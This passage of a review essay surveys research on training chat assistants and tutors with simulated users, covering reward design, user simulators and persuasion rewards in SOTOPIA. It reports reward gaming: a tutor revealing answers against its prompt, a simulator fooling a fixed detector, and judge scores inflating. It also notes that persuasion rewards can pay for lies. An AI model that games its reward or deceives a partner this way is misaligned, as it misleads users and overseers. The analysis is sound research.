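With online DPO, BLEU rose from 32.2 to 36.8 and interactivity doubled. The average document conversation also shortened from 2,490 generated tokens to 2,000. Wu and colleagues summarise the gains as 18.5% better task performance and 46.3% more interactivity than the best baselines. The first figure is relative, which makes the gain sound larger than it is. In maths, the improvement over the proactive prompt is four percentage points, or eight more problems out of 200.

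The interactivity results need more caution, because the judge's interactivity score was part of the reward. The judge was told to give the top mark only to an assistant that "asks all relevant questions", so a higher score after training mostly confirms that the training worked as designed. BLEU and token counts were also part of the reward, but they at least measure a finished document and the amount of text. PPO also produced better documents and programs than online DPO despite considerably lower interactivity, so a higher interactivity score doesn't always mean better output.

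The ablation is better evidence that looking ahead matters. On document editing, Wu and colleagues compared multiturn-aware rewards with windows of one, two and three turns against three immediate rewards: a judge's helpfulness score, task success alone, and the full formula with no simulated future turns. The last differs from the multiturn-aware reward only in the window, and it did worse on all three measures. Longer windows generally helped, and two turns seemed the best compromise between performance and computation.

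In one coding example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The original Llama writes one that also converts the text to lower case and removes common words, which the user never requested. This program received a higher helpfulness score than a clarifying question did, and task success was zero for both. The question scored much higher only with a window of two or three turns, because by then the user had answered and the assistant had written a correct program.

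The tendency to ask for clarification also carried over to a different task. Wu and colleagues gave the model they had trained on coding a set of questions about short stories, some of them ambiguous. It asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16.3% for the original Llama, but it also answered fewer of the clear questions directly (72.3%, compared with 90.4%). The model had learned to ask more often in general, but it had apparently also learned something about when to ask, because the increase was larger for ambiguous questions.

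### A study with 201 people

Wu and colleagues then recruited 201 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each person wrote a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with one of three anonymous assistants: the original Llama, Llama with the proactive prompt, or the trained model. Participants first made rough notes, then exchanged at least eight messages with the assistant, and rated the document and the interaction from 1 to 10.

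The headline results are a 17.6% increase in user satisfaction and a 10.4% reduction in time spent, relative to the original Llama. The satisfaction figure appears to be a difference in percentage points, since 56.9% of people who used the trained model rated their document "very good" (9 or 10), against 39.3% for the original. These percentages are consistent with groups of about 60 people. In groups that small, a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in 20 even if the two assistants were equally good.

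The average ratings changed much less. *CollabLLM*, an article on Microsoft's website, reports that the trained model beat the best baseline by 0.12 points for document quality and 0.14 for the interaction, and saved users 129 seconds. As far as this study shows, people did benefit, but the gain was modest compared with the doubled interactivity in simulation.

Participants' comments fit the purpose of the training. One complained that the original model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything", and another said the trained model raised things they had never thought of. But the trained model also asked one participant to repeat information they had already given.

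The participants started with only a rough idea of what to write, but the simulated user had a finished article in its prompt. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) objects to the assumption that users already know what they want, arguing that clarifying questions can bring out a hidden goal but not one that the user hasn't formed yet. One good result on writing tasks also can't show how well role-playing simulators stand in for people more generally.

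In *MultiSessionCollab*, Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues (2026) train an assistant to write notes after each session so that it doesn't have to rediscover a user's preferences in every new conversation. The simulated user has three preferences, such as wanting short answers with the main points at the end, and corrects the assistant when a reply violates one. An LLM judge rewards notes that cover all the corrections without inventing any. The task success of a 7B Qwen model fell by 1.03% with untrained notes and rose by 3.43% with trained notes. A study with 19 people also found that notes helped. The reward is based on what the user said during the conversation, and training doesn't test whether the notes improve the next one.

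### Combining rewards from many turns

Some simulated tasks reward the assistant whenever it makes progress, so the trainer has to decide how to combine rewards from different turns. *UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of doing this in eight environments, called gyms. In one, the assistant plans a trip for a user who reveals preferences only in conversation. In another, it has to guess what the user is thinking of. A language model writes the user's messages, while fixed rules track progress.

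The first choice concerns the score for a whole conversation, which GRPO needs in order to compare eight attempts at the same task. If $r_t$ is the reward at turn $t$, the score can be a plain sum or a discounted one:

$$R_{\text{sum}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t, \qquad R_{\text{disc}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,t-1} r_t, \qquad 0 \le \gamma \le 1.$$

Suppose a correct guess earns a reward of 1 and nothing else earns a reward. The rewards then sum to 1 whether the assistant guesses correctly on turn 4 or turn 8. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, for example, the discounted scores are 0.73 and 0.48, so the model learns to reach the answer sooner. Playpen's reward for Taboo, which fell with each extra guess, had the same effect.

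The second choice is how much credit each turn gets. Training quickly collapsed when each turn got exactly the reward it earned. Most turns receive no reward, including the questions in the guessing game that narrow down the options and make the final guess possible.

Qian and colleagues therefore tested three alternatives. The first treats every turn equally, as ordinary GRPO does. The second credits a turn with its own reward plus the discounted rewards of all later turns. The third rescales each turn's own reward so that 0 becomes 0.5 and 1 stays 1. The table gives average scores over all eight gyms for two sizes of Qwen3.

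| Credit for each turn | Score for the conversation | 8B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Discounted | 0.565 | 0.527 |
| Own and later rewards | Discounted | 0.554 | 0.490 |
| Rescaled own reward | Discounted | 0.534 | 0.515 |
| Equal | Plain sum | 0.508 | 0.466 |

Replacing the plain sum with the discounted score added about 0.06 at both sizes. The more elaborate ways of dividing credit did slightly worse than equal credit. Qian and colleagues suggest that the rules were too crude. Rescaling gives a perceptive question and a pointless one the same 0.5, and counting later rewards favours turns just before a success, even if the decisive question came much earlier.

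*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) uses a more specific signal, rewarding each clarifying question as well as the final answer. Each question's reward is based on a log-likelihood ratio that estimates how much information the question added. A frozen model computes this estimate so that the standard doesn't shift as the assistant learns. This comes closer to rewarding a question for what it achieved, but the study's simulated user knows the user's full intent and can always supply the missing fact.

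All eight trained models in *UserRL* scored higher overall than GPT-4o (0.445), and seven of them beat Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.470), though neither GPT-4o nor Gemini was trained in the gyms. The untrained 4B model scored 0.293. However, nearly half of the test cases are travel planning, which was one of the five training gyms and accounts for almost three quarters of the 4B model's improvement. Scores improved less in the three gyms that Qian and colleagues kept for testing. In the guessing game the score rose from 0.488 to 0.610, or five more correct guesses in 41 games, and in the other two it hardly changed.

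Supervised training also contributed to these gains. Before reinforcement learning, the models were trained to imitate conversations in which GPT-4o played both the assistant and the user. Models that skipped this step stopped improving early and at a lower level. Similarly, the weakest speakers in the summarisation game never produced anything worth reinforcing.

Qian and colleagues used Qwen3-32B as the simulated user during reinforcement learning and GPT-4o in testing. This only weakly tests whether the models can cope with a new partner, because they had already been trained to imitate conversations with GPT-4o as the user. Using GPT-4o during reinforcement learning as well worked somewhat better but cost much more. Making the simulated user less helpful does not necessarily improve training. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) reports that agents trained with users whose replies were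 missing information served such users no better than agents trained with informative users.

In a smaller test, people replaced the simulated user in two gyms, and scores rose. In the guessing game, the 8B model scored 0.780 with people, up from 0.561 with GPT-4o. GPT-4o tended to answer "Yes", "No" or "Maybe", while people treated the game as a joint effort and offered hints. This suggests that the models can use richer answers, but the reported test didn't compare them with an untrained model, so it mainly shows that people were easier partners.

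### Tutors rewarded for a student's later success

In most of these tasks, the user wants the answer, but a student may learn nothing from being given it. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained a tutor with a reward that depends on what a simulated student can do after the conversation.

The tutor is a 7B Qwen model and the student a frozen Llama-3.1-8B. They discuss a maths problem that the student solves between 1% and 60% of the time on its own. After at most 16 turns, the student attempts the problem several times, and the share of correct answers is the solve rate $r_{\text{sol}}$. Two prompts for an LLM judge then ask whether the tutor gave away the answer and whether it was helpful. The judge answers each prompt twice, and $r_{\text{ped}}$ is 1 if it accepts the conversation every time and 0 otherwise. The reward is

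$$r = r_{\text{sol}} - \lambda\,(1 - r_{\text{ped}}),$$

where $\lambda$ is the penalty for a conversation that the judge rejects.

Suppose a tutor states the answer. The student is then always right, but the judge rejects the conversation, so the reward is $1 - \lambda$. Now suppose the tutor only gives hints, the judge accepts the conversation, and the student is right 60% of the time. The average reward is then 0.6, so stating the answer gets a higher reward when $\lambda$ is below 0.4.

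The trained tutors behaved accordingly. In the table, the gain is the increase in the student's solve rate from before the conversation to after it. The teaching score comes from a reward model that was not used in training, and a judge from a different model family assessed whether the tutor had revealed the solution.

| Tutor | Gain in solve rate (points) | Solution revealed (%) | Teaching score |
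|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen 7B | 11.3 | 29.3 | −0.2 |
| SFT on accepted conversations | 8.9 | 36.0 | −0.3 |
| Multi-turn DPO | 16.4 | 35.6 | 0.2 |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5 | −2.8 |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1 | 2.7 |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6 | 3.9 |
| λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4 | 3.2 |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1 | 3.6 |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| Judge's verdict only, no reward for solving | 7.6 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
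| LearnLM 2.0 Flash (Google's tutoring model) | 4.3 | 0.9 | 6.8 |

With no penalty, the tutor revealed the solution in almost nine out of ten conversations, even though its prompt told it not to. A penalty of 0.5 reduced this to one in four and lowered the student's gain by only about five points, which seems a very good trade-off. Higher penalties reduced both further, though the results vary enough that small differences between settings probably mean little.

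The tutor trained without a reward for solving had as high a teaching score as the one at $\lambda = 0.75$, but its student improved by less than a third as much. LearnLM had the highest teaching score and one of the smallest gains. A tutor can evidently satisfy a judge of good teaching without helping this student much, and the outcome reward corrects for that. The judge's score helps too, since the outcome reward alone produced a tutor that gave away answers.

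As in Playpen, reinforcement learning also damaged the tutor's own abilities less than SFT did. The original model solved 75.4% of MATH500, a set of difficult maths problems. After SFT this fell to 66.0%, while a tutor trained with a stricter form of the penalty solved 73.6%.

The solve rate is a weak measure of learning. The student's weights never change, and it attempts the same problem with the whole conversation in its context, so it can succeed by copying a number from the tutor's last message. The formula scores this as a perfect lesson. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that measuring real learning requires a later test on new problems, and they did not try the tutor with real students.

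*The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) argues that a reward for learning favours teaching over giving answers only if the measurement of learning meets certain conditions. Its 27-billion-parameter tutor had the highest win rate against human teachers' replies of any tutor tested on a set of maths dialogues, as judged by a reward model for teaching quality. But the simulated student was a single frozen model without a person's moods or limited memory, and the reward gave the tutor no incentive to encourage the student.

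A more realistic simulated student might help train a better tutor. *StudentSim* (2026) trained a model to simulate chess students and used it to reward a tutor. In a study with people, this tutor did better than one trained with GPT-5.4 in the student's role. The better tutor's reward also included learned scores for factual grounding and teaching style, so the simulated student may not account for all of the difference.

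## Whether skills learned with simulated users carry over to people

The chess study compared tutors trained with different simulated students, but the tutors' rewards differed as well. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained chat assistants and varied only the simulated user. When the simulated user was a role-playing chat model, people liked the trained assistant no better than the model it started from.

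Suh and colleagues explain the problem in terms of reinforcement learning, where a *transition function* gives the probability of each situation that can follow an action. A chat assistant's action is its reply, and the next situation is the conversation with the user's response added. The user is therefore the transition function:

$$u_{t+1} \sim P_{\text{user}}(\cdot \mid z, o_t, a_t), \qquad o_{t+1} = (o_t, a_t, u_{t+1}).$$

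Here $o_t$ is the conversation up to the user's latest message, $a_t$ is the assistant's reply, $u_{t+1}$ is the user's response, and $z$ is the user's goal, which the assistant can't see.

Chat models playing the role of a user tend to be cooperative and well organised, and to respond to the same reply in much the same way every time. But people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and lose patience. In one example from WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with OpenAI's chat models, someone wants to turn a website into a PDF, responds to a list of instructions with "Can you do that for me?", and leaves when the assistant can't.

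An unrealistic partner can teach the wrong habit even if the reward is right. Suppose that writing a draft immediately earns 0.6. Asking a question first earns 0.9 if the user answers it and 0.2 if the user doesn't. If the user answers with probability $q$, asking earns $0.2 + 0.7q$ on average, which is better than drafting only when $q$ is above about 0.57. With a role-playing simulator that answers 95% of questions, asking earns 0.865, so the assistant learns to ask. With people who answer 40% of them, it earns 0.48, and the assistant would have done better to write the draft. (These numbers are invented, but the negotiators in *Deal or No Deal?* failed in a similar way when people didn't give in as the frozen partner had.)

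### Training the same assistant with different users

All the assistants began as Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter chat model, and were trained with GRPO on conversations of up to five turns. Two LLM judges, which could see the user's goal, scored each conversation for helpfulness from 0 to 10, and their average score was the reward. One training run used about 100,000 simulated conversations.

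Suh and colleagues made all four simulators from the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and gave each one a short summary of what a real WildChat user had wanted. The basic role-playing simulator follows the instructions from CollabLLM and writes every user message. Another version starts with the real user's first message and role-plays the rest. A third version also draws a persona at random, such as someone who is impatient or makes many typos. All five conversations in a GRPO group have the same persona, so that an assistant doesn't get a below-average score just for being paired with a difficult user.

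The *fine-tuned simulator* learned from about 269,000 English WildChat conversations by predicting what the person wrote next. Its loss is ordinary next-token training with the roles reversed:

$$L(\phi) = -\sum_t \log p_\phi(u_t \mid z, u_1, a_1, \ldots, u_{t-1}, a_{t-1}).$$

It also learned when people end a conversation. During the assistant's training its weights stayed fixed and it started from a real first message.

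Suh and colleagues tested the assistants on WildBench, a benchmark of 1,024 difficult conversations held out from WildChat. The assistant writes the last reply in each conversation, and three LLM judges not used in training check it against a list of about 11 requirements. An assistant wins a comparison if its reply meets more requirements than its opponent's.

They also recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing. Each person saw replies from two anonymous assistants side by side and chose the better one at every turn, for at least five turns. In both tests a tie counts as half a win.

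| Simulator used in training | WildBench: wins against the untrained model (%) | WildBench: requirements met (%) | People: wins against the untrained model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 51.1 | – |
| Role-playing | 55.4 | 53.6 | 50.6 |
| Role-playing after a real first message | 59.9 | 56.6 | Not tested |
| The same with personas | 61.3 | 57.7 | Not tested |
| Fine-tuned | 68.4 | 61.5 | 58.1 |

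In tests with people, the assistant trained with the basic role-playing simulator had a win rate with a 95% confidence interval of 46.5% to 54.9%, so the training may have had no effect. The interval for the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator was 54.3% to 61.8%. When people compared these two assistants directly, they preferred the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator 57.3% of the time, a clear but modest advantage.

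The participants tested only the weakest of the three role-playing set-ups. On WildBench, adding real first messages raised the win rate by 4.5 points, and adding personas raised it little more. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator beat the one trained with personas 58.5% of the time, but WildBench comes from the same source as the fine-tuning data, which probably favours that simulator. It is not known whether people would also notice a difference between the assistants trained with the fine-tuned simulator and with the best role-playing set-up.

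The advantage over basic role-play was largest in creative writing (12.9 points on the checklist), with similar gains in role-playing tasks and editing. There was no significant difference in maths or coding. Consistent with this pattern, participants often called the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator personal and attentive to context, though some found its responses too long or too literary. They liked the complete drafts from the assistant trained with basic role-play but complained that it was stiff and used too many bullet points. Training with realistic simulated users seems to have improved how the assistant handled a request without making it much better at solving problems.

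A larger simulator helped only if it was fine-tuned. Suh and colleagues replaced the model behind the persona version with Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, which are much stronger chat models. The assistant's WildBench win rate against the untrained model was 61.3% with the original simulator, 60.0% with Qwen3-14B and 63.3% with Qwen3-32B, differences too small to count as an improvement. With fine-tuned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, it was 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0%. Nearly all of that gain came between 14 and 32 billion parameters, so it is hard to say how regular the trend is. The smallest fine-tuned simulator still produced a better score than the largest persona simulator. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger chat model writes more fluently but no more like a user, while a larger fine-tuned model imitates users more closely.

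Another comparison makes it less certain that the simulated conversations were what helped. Suh and colleagues trained an assistant with the same judges but no simulator. It received real WildChat conversations up to one of the user's messages, wrote one reply and got a reward for it. On WildBench, this assistant beat the untrained model 67.9% of the time and was about even with the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator, beating it 49.3% of the time.

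WildBench suits the single-reply method because it also scores one reply to a fixed conversation, so it can't give credit for a question that helps only later. In conversations with simulated users, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored higher than the one trained with the single-reply method, but only by 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100. People did not compare these two assistants. Much of the benefit could therefore come from exposure to what real users write, which doesn't require simulating users.

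### Testing with an unfamiliar partner

Developers often test an assistant with the same simulator that trained it, so the test can't show whether the assistant has merely adapted to that simulator. Suh and colleagues therefore tested every assistant with every simulator. They also fine-tuned an extra simulator on later WildChat conversations, mostly with newer OpenAI models, and used it only for testing. The table gives the judges' average scores, rescaled to 0–100, for some of these pairs.

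| Partner in the test | Untrained | Trained with role-play | Trained with role-play and personas | Trained with the fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-playing with personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned on later conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

Scores are comparable only within a row, where the partner stays the same and the assistant varies. A cooperative user makes any assistant look better, and even the untrained model scored 7.6 points lower with the fine-tuned simulator. The assistant trained with basic role-play scored 88.5 with its own partner and 72.9 with the fine-tuned simulator, but this drop doesn't measure how much skill it lost.

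A row-by-row reading of the table still supports Suh and colleagues. The assistants trained with basic role-play and with the fine-tuned simulator scored 0.2 points apart with the role-playing partner and 9.6 points apart with the fine-tuned partner. With partners it had not encountered in training, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator also did at least as well as the others. It had apparently learned to deal with a wider range of users.

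Suh and colleagues also found that the assistant trained with role-play after a real first message fell further behind in longer conversations with the fine-tuned partner. With the role-playing partner, the gap stayed about the same as conversations got longer. A possible explanation is that each unfamiliar response leads to a conversation less like those in training, where the next reply is likely to be worse.

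Suh and colleagues propose such tests as a cheaper substitute for a study with people. The tests seem useful for choosing between trained assistants, but they exaggerated the benefit of training. With the fine-tuned partner, the assistant trained with basic role-play scored 12 points higher than the untrained model, yet people had no preference between the two. The same two judges had supplied the training reward, so some of the 12 points may come from the assistant having learned to score well with them. On WildBench, which was scored by other judges, the share of requirements the assistant met was only 2.5 points higher than the untrained model's.

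### Why CollabLLM's users saw an improvement

CollabLLM also trained its assistant with a role-playing simulator, and people rated the assistant somewhat higher than the original model and finished their tasks sooner with it. Suh and colleagues used CollabLLM's simulator instructions and writing tasks, which makes their different result harder to dismiss.

The two results may conflict less than they seem to. CollabLLM's benefit was small, and Suh and colleagues' data are consistent with a win rate of up to about 55%, so chance could explain why only one study found a benefit.

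The rewards also differed. Wu and colleagues rewarded brevity and interactivity as well as the quality of the finished document. Suh and colleagues' judges scored only general helpfulness, which does less to encourage an assistant to ask questions or be brief. A role-playing user may be good enough when the reward also depends on a concrete result.

Some of CollabLLM's improvement may have come from GPT-4o, a stronger model that wrote the candidate replies for the supervised stage, rather than from the simulated user. Suh and colleagues' assistants learned only from their own replies. The starting models also differed, and Suh and colleagues' smaller Qwen model may have had different weaknesses from CollabLLM's Llama.

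Suh and colleagues also measured success in a way that gives little credit for planning ahead. At each turn, participants chose between replies from two assistants, and the conversation continued from the chosen reply, which both assistants saw. If one assistant asked a useful question and the user answered, the other could use the answer on the next turn. In CollabLLM's study, each person worked with one assistant throughout, so a good question could improve the final rating. Choosing a reply at each turn is closer to giving a preference label. This difference could hide a benefit of role-play training, but it can't explain why the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won under the same rules.

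It is unclear which of these differences matters most. Neither study combined CollabLLM's reward with a fine-tuned simulator, and Suh and colleagues did not have anyone work with a single assistant from start to finish. The studies suggest that training with a role-playing simulator can modestly benefit people in some set-ups, but that a high score with that simulator is poor evidence of such a benefit.

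### Simulators trained on human data

Suh and colleagues' fine-tuned simulator follows the design of UserLM, which Naous, Laban and colleagues introduced in *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025). Both learned from WildChat to predict the next user message. According to Suh and colleagues, earlier work of this kind built simulators or used them to evaluate assistants but didn't study their effect on an assistant's training. The evidence from people therefore concerns Suh and colleagues' simulator, not UserLM.

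A simulator that imitates users sounds natural but often fails to pursue its goal. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) measured both qualities in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*. They broke each user's goal into separate pieces of information and checked how many the simulator conveyed. They also used three detectors that classify users as real or simulated, and counted a conversation as natural if at least one detector classified the simulated user as real. To be valid, a conversation had to be natural, convey at least 80% of the information, end properly and avoid basic faults such as repeating an earlier message.

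| Source of the user's messages | Information conveyed (%) | Natural (%) | Valid (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted to role-play | 79.7 | 10.2 | 6.7 |
| UserLM-8B | 64.2 | 50.2 | 13.0 |
| Suh and colleagues' fine-tuned simulator | 60.7 | 40.9 | 14.1 |
| UserLM-2.0 | 88.0 | 71.8 | 46.2 |
| Real users | 96.0 | 100.0 | 80.2 |

The simulator that gave Suh and colleagues their best result with people thus produced valid conversations only about one time in seven. A simulator can evidently be useful for training even if it doesn't reliably convey its goal. This might not hold for a reward like CollabLLM's, which would penalise an assistant for missing details that the simulated user never mentioned.

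UserLM-2.0 is Gul and colleagues' attempt to improve both qualities at once. They first fine-tuned a Llama model on real user messages, then trained it with GRPO on the reward

$$r = r_{\text{quality}}\,(r_{\text{coverage}} + r_{\text{naturalness}} + r_{\text{termination}}).$$

The quality term is 0 if the conversation has any of the basic faults and 1 otherwise. Coverage is the share of the information that the user conveys, and the termination term rewards ending the conversation only after the user has conveyed all of it. For naturalness, a small network called a *discriminator* learns to distinguish real users' messages from the simulator's, and the simulator receives a reward of 1 if the discriminator classifies its messages as real.

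Gul and colleagues had to retrain the discriminator every 25 steps on the simulator's latest conversations. When they left it fixed, the simulator learned within 75 steps to fool it by writing longer messages over fewer turns. Only 11.3% of the resulting conversations passed as natural, compared with 42.0% when the reward ignored naturalness. A speaker trained with a fixed listener can likewise learn to exploit that listener's quirks.

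Even with retraining, a detector specialised in one simulator's writing recognised UserLM-2.0 more easily than the version before reinforcement learning, and the average probability it assigned to the messages being real fell from 25.3% to 9.4%. The gain in naturalness in the table therefore depends on the choice of detector. Gul and colleagues tested the simulator but did not train an assistant with it, so they offer no evidence about what people would gain.

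A simulator that is trained to reproduce one recorded message is penalised for other things the same person could easily have said. *Turing-RL* avoids this by rewarding messages that a judge can't tell from the real user's. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, show an LLM judge the user's earlier messages and two possible responses, one real and one generated. The judge gives a score $s$ from 1, if the real one is clearly the person's, to 7, if it takes the generated one for the person's. The reward is

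$$r = \frac{\min(s,5)-1}{6}.$$

When the judge can't tell the simulator from a real person, the score is 4, which gives a reward of 0.5. Wang and colleagues capped the reward at about 0.67 because in early experiments the simulator learned to seem more human to the judge than the actual people did.

They then asked 360 people to pick out the real user's response. In chat, participants chose the Turing-RL simulator's response 57% of the time, significantly more often than they chose the response of a simulator with supervised training only (49%) or one rewarded for matching the content of the real response (50%). In Reddit discussions, the Turing-RL simulator did no better than the content-matching one. These choices are weak evidence, since participants were usually worse than an LLM judge at spotting the generated response. Participants judged a simulator's individual messages, and Wang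 and colleagues leave training assistants to future work.

Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, used their simulator to train an agent. MIMESIS first learns to continue human conversations from the user's side. It then trains on conversations in which people reported why they sent each message and what they thought of the reply, and learns to write a similar private thought before each of its own messages. Finally, it trains with reinforcement learning on a range of simulation tasks, which include practising 13 awkward habits of real users, such as changing the requirements or not answering a clarifying question. These habits are judged on whether they appear at a sensible point in the conversation and fit the facts of the scenario.

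Phan and colleagues froze the simulator, MIMESIS, and used it to train an agent in the gyms from *UserRL*. They trained a second agent with GPT-5.5 as the user, then tested both agents with nine simulated users that neither had trained with. The agent trained with MIMESIS scored higher with all nine, averaging 29.5 against 26.1.

They also tried to get more from each conversation than a single reward. After a conversation, a coaching model reads the simulator's private thought and next message, then writes a note on how the agent could have replied better. A copy of the agent rescores the original reply given this note. An extra training term then reinforces each token with weight $\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the increase in the token's log-probability due to the note and $\beta$ sets how strongly the weight responds to $\Delta$.

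This term uses what Horst and colleagues call feedback from inside the conversation, and it can give each token a different weight. But the weight is one half when the note makes no difference and is never negative, so the term can reinforce a bad choice less but can't discourage it. Adding the term to GRPO raised the average score to 31.1.

The results for MIMESIS are encouraging because the advantage held for nine quite different partners. But the main evaluation had no human users, and the role-play-trained assistant in Suh and colleagues' experiment also improved with an unfamiliar simulator, yet people did not like it any better. The gyms measure progress with fixed rules, so the agent has less opportunity to succeed by appealing to a judge's taste. Even so, people may respond to it differently from all nine simulators.

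Most of this work is in English, but Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MUSE*, trained a Chinese-language simulator on conversations from six fields, including medicine and customer service. A reward model trained on experts' scores rates each message for human likeness, consistency with the user's profile and coherence. This reward, too, measures how well the simulator imitates a user, and better imitation does not necessarily make it a better training partner.

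A simulator can also become less realistic as the assistant changes during training. Suh and colleagues' simulator learned how people responded to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so it may react unrealistically to replies unlike theirs, and an assistant could learn to exploit those reactions. Suh and colleagues suggest starting simulations from real conversations and continuing them for only a few turns, which limits how far errors can build up. But a short simulation leaves out the later benefits of a good question, the same trade-off as with CollabLLM's forward window. They also suggest retraining the simulator on new conversations between people and the updated assistant, which requires collecting some of the human data that simulation was supposed to replace.

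## Rewards for persuading, negotiating and pleasing a partner

Several studies reward a language model for what it gets a partner to do, choose or approve. The simulated users and students described so far wanted the model's help, so a result that was good for them usually earned a good reward. Here the model is more like a salesperson or a political candidate, who may get what they want from people without helping them.

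An early example, *I love your chain mail!* (Prabhumoye, Li and colleagues, 2020), uses a text game set in a medieval fantasy world. The agent played a character and had to get another character to perform a given action, such as smiling or putting on chain mail. The reward was 1 if the partner did it within the allowed number of turns (one or three) and 0 otherwise. The agent could talk but not take actions in the game.

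The partner was a frozen model trained to imitate human players. The agent chose its lines from 111,000 written by people, and reinforcement learning changed only a small part of the agent. In one version, that part picked a topic, such as prayer or asking for a favour. In the other, it picked from the lines that an imitation model ranked most likely. Prabhumoye and colleagues chose this design largely to prevent language drift. Both versions did better than the imitation model alone.

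These restrictions keep the agent writing in English, but they don't affect what it uses English for. The agent earns a reward of 1 if the knight smiles, whether it offered a sincere compliment or a false promise.

### Two characters with private goals

Later work mostly uses SOTOPIA, an environment that Zhou and colleagues built to test social skills. Two language models play characters in a scenario, and each has a goal that the other can't see. They can speak, make gestures, act or leave. An LLM judge then scores each character on seven dimensions, and the overall score is the average.

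The last column of the table gives a sample annotation from the instructions to human raters. In it, Donovan persuades his friend Noah to watch a comedy with him, partly by offering to buy him a boba tea.

| Dimension | Range | What it measures | Donovan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | Progress towards the private goal | 9 |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Natural, realistic behaviour | 9 |
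| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | New and important information gained | 2 |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Whether the relationship improved | 3 |
| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | Gains or losses | −1 |
| Secret | −10 to 0 | Whether the character gave away a secret | 0 |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Breaches of moral rules or laws | 0 |

Donovan's overall score is 22/7, or about 3.1, out of a maximum of about 5.7. None of the dimensions measures honesty, so if Donovan had lied about the film, his score would have fallen only if the judge noticed the lie and counted it as a breach of social rules, or if the lie harmed the friendship.

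*SOTOPIA-π* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) used the judge's scores to select training data. GPT-4 invented 100 new social tasks for each round of training, and pairs of models played each task ten times with different characters. GPT-4 then rated how far each character had achieved its goal, and supervised fine-tuning trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on the highly rated conversations. In the imitation stage, GPT-4 played both characters. In the self-reinforcement stage, the Mistral model played both and learned from the best 20% of its own conversations on each task.

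For the test, the trained models talked to GPT-3.5 in 28 conversations drawn from the 14 hardest scenarios. The table compares GPT-4's ratings of goal completion with people's. The correlation measures how well the two sets of ratings agree on which conversations went better.

| Model | GPT-4's rating | People's rating | Difference | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Mistral 7B | 3.25 | 2.89 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
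| Self-reinforcement | 3.96 | 3.32 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Imitation of GPT-4 | 4.82 | 3.55 | 1.27 | 0.73 |
| Imitation, then self-reinforcement | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 | 0.86 |

GPT-4 rated the best trained model almost as high as itself, an improvement of 2.46 points. Human raters saw an improvement of only 1.40 points and placed the model almost a full point below GPT-4. GPT-4's ratings had become more inflated as training selected for high ratings. A preference for its own style can't fully explain this, because GPT-4 overrated its own conversations by only 0.64 points.

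These figures are rough because each model had only 28 conversations. The improvement in people's goal ratings over the original Mistral was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059), but the improvements in believability, relationship and social rules were.

The training helped the model's partner, GPT-3.5, rather than making the model exploit it. People gave GPT-3.5 a goal score of 2.98 when it talked to the original Mistral and 5.55 when it talked to the best trained model, whose own score was lower. One possible reason is that Wang and colleagues' method of selecting conversations for imitation partly rewarded agreements that suited both sides. They took the two best conversations for each character in each task, then added others only if both characters had done well enough.

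In one scenario, a character's goal is to injure someone. The original model expressed the intention to do so in all of its conversations, and the best trained model did in 44%. But this was a single scenario with nine conversations per model, and the model that had only imitated GPT-4 still expressed that intention every time and used more toxic words than the original.

### Giving each utterance its own score

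A single score for a whole conversation leaves the same credit-assignment problem as in the dialogue games. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) add in *SOTOPIA-RL* that some useful utterances don't advance the goal directly. For example, a friendly remark may only keep the other person talking.

They therefore had GPT-4o read each finished conversation $\tau$ and decide how much each utterance $a_t$ had contributed, on a scale from 0 to 1. The utterance's reward is this contribution $A(a_t,\tau)$ multiplied by the score $G$ for the whole conversation:

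$$r_t = G \cdot A(a_t, \tau).$$

The most useful utterance in a conversation with a goal score of 9 can earn a reward of 9, and a moderately useful one 4.5. If the conversation scores only 3, no utterance can earn more than 3, so the result still influences every reward. Yu and colleagues calculate these rewards separately for goal completion, relationship and knowledge, rescale them to a 0–1 range, and use their average.

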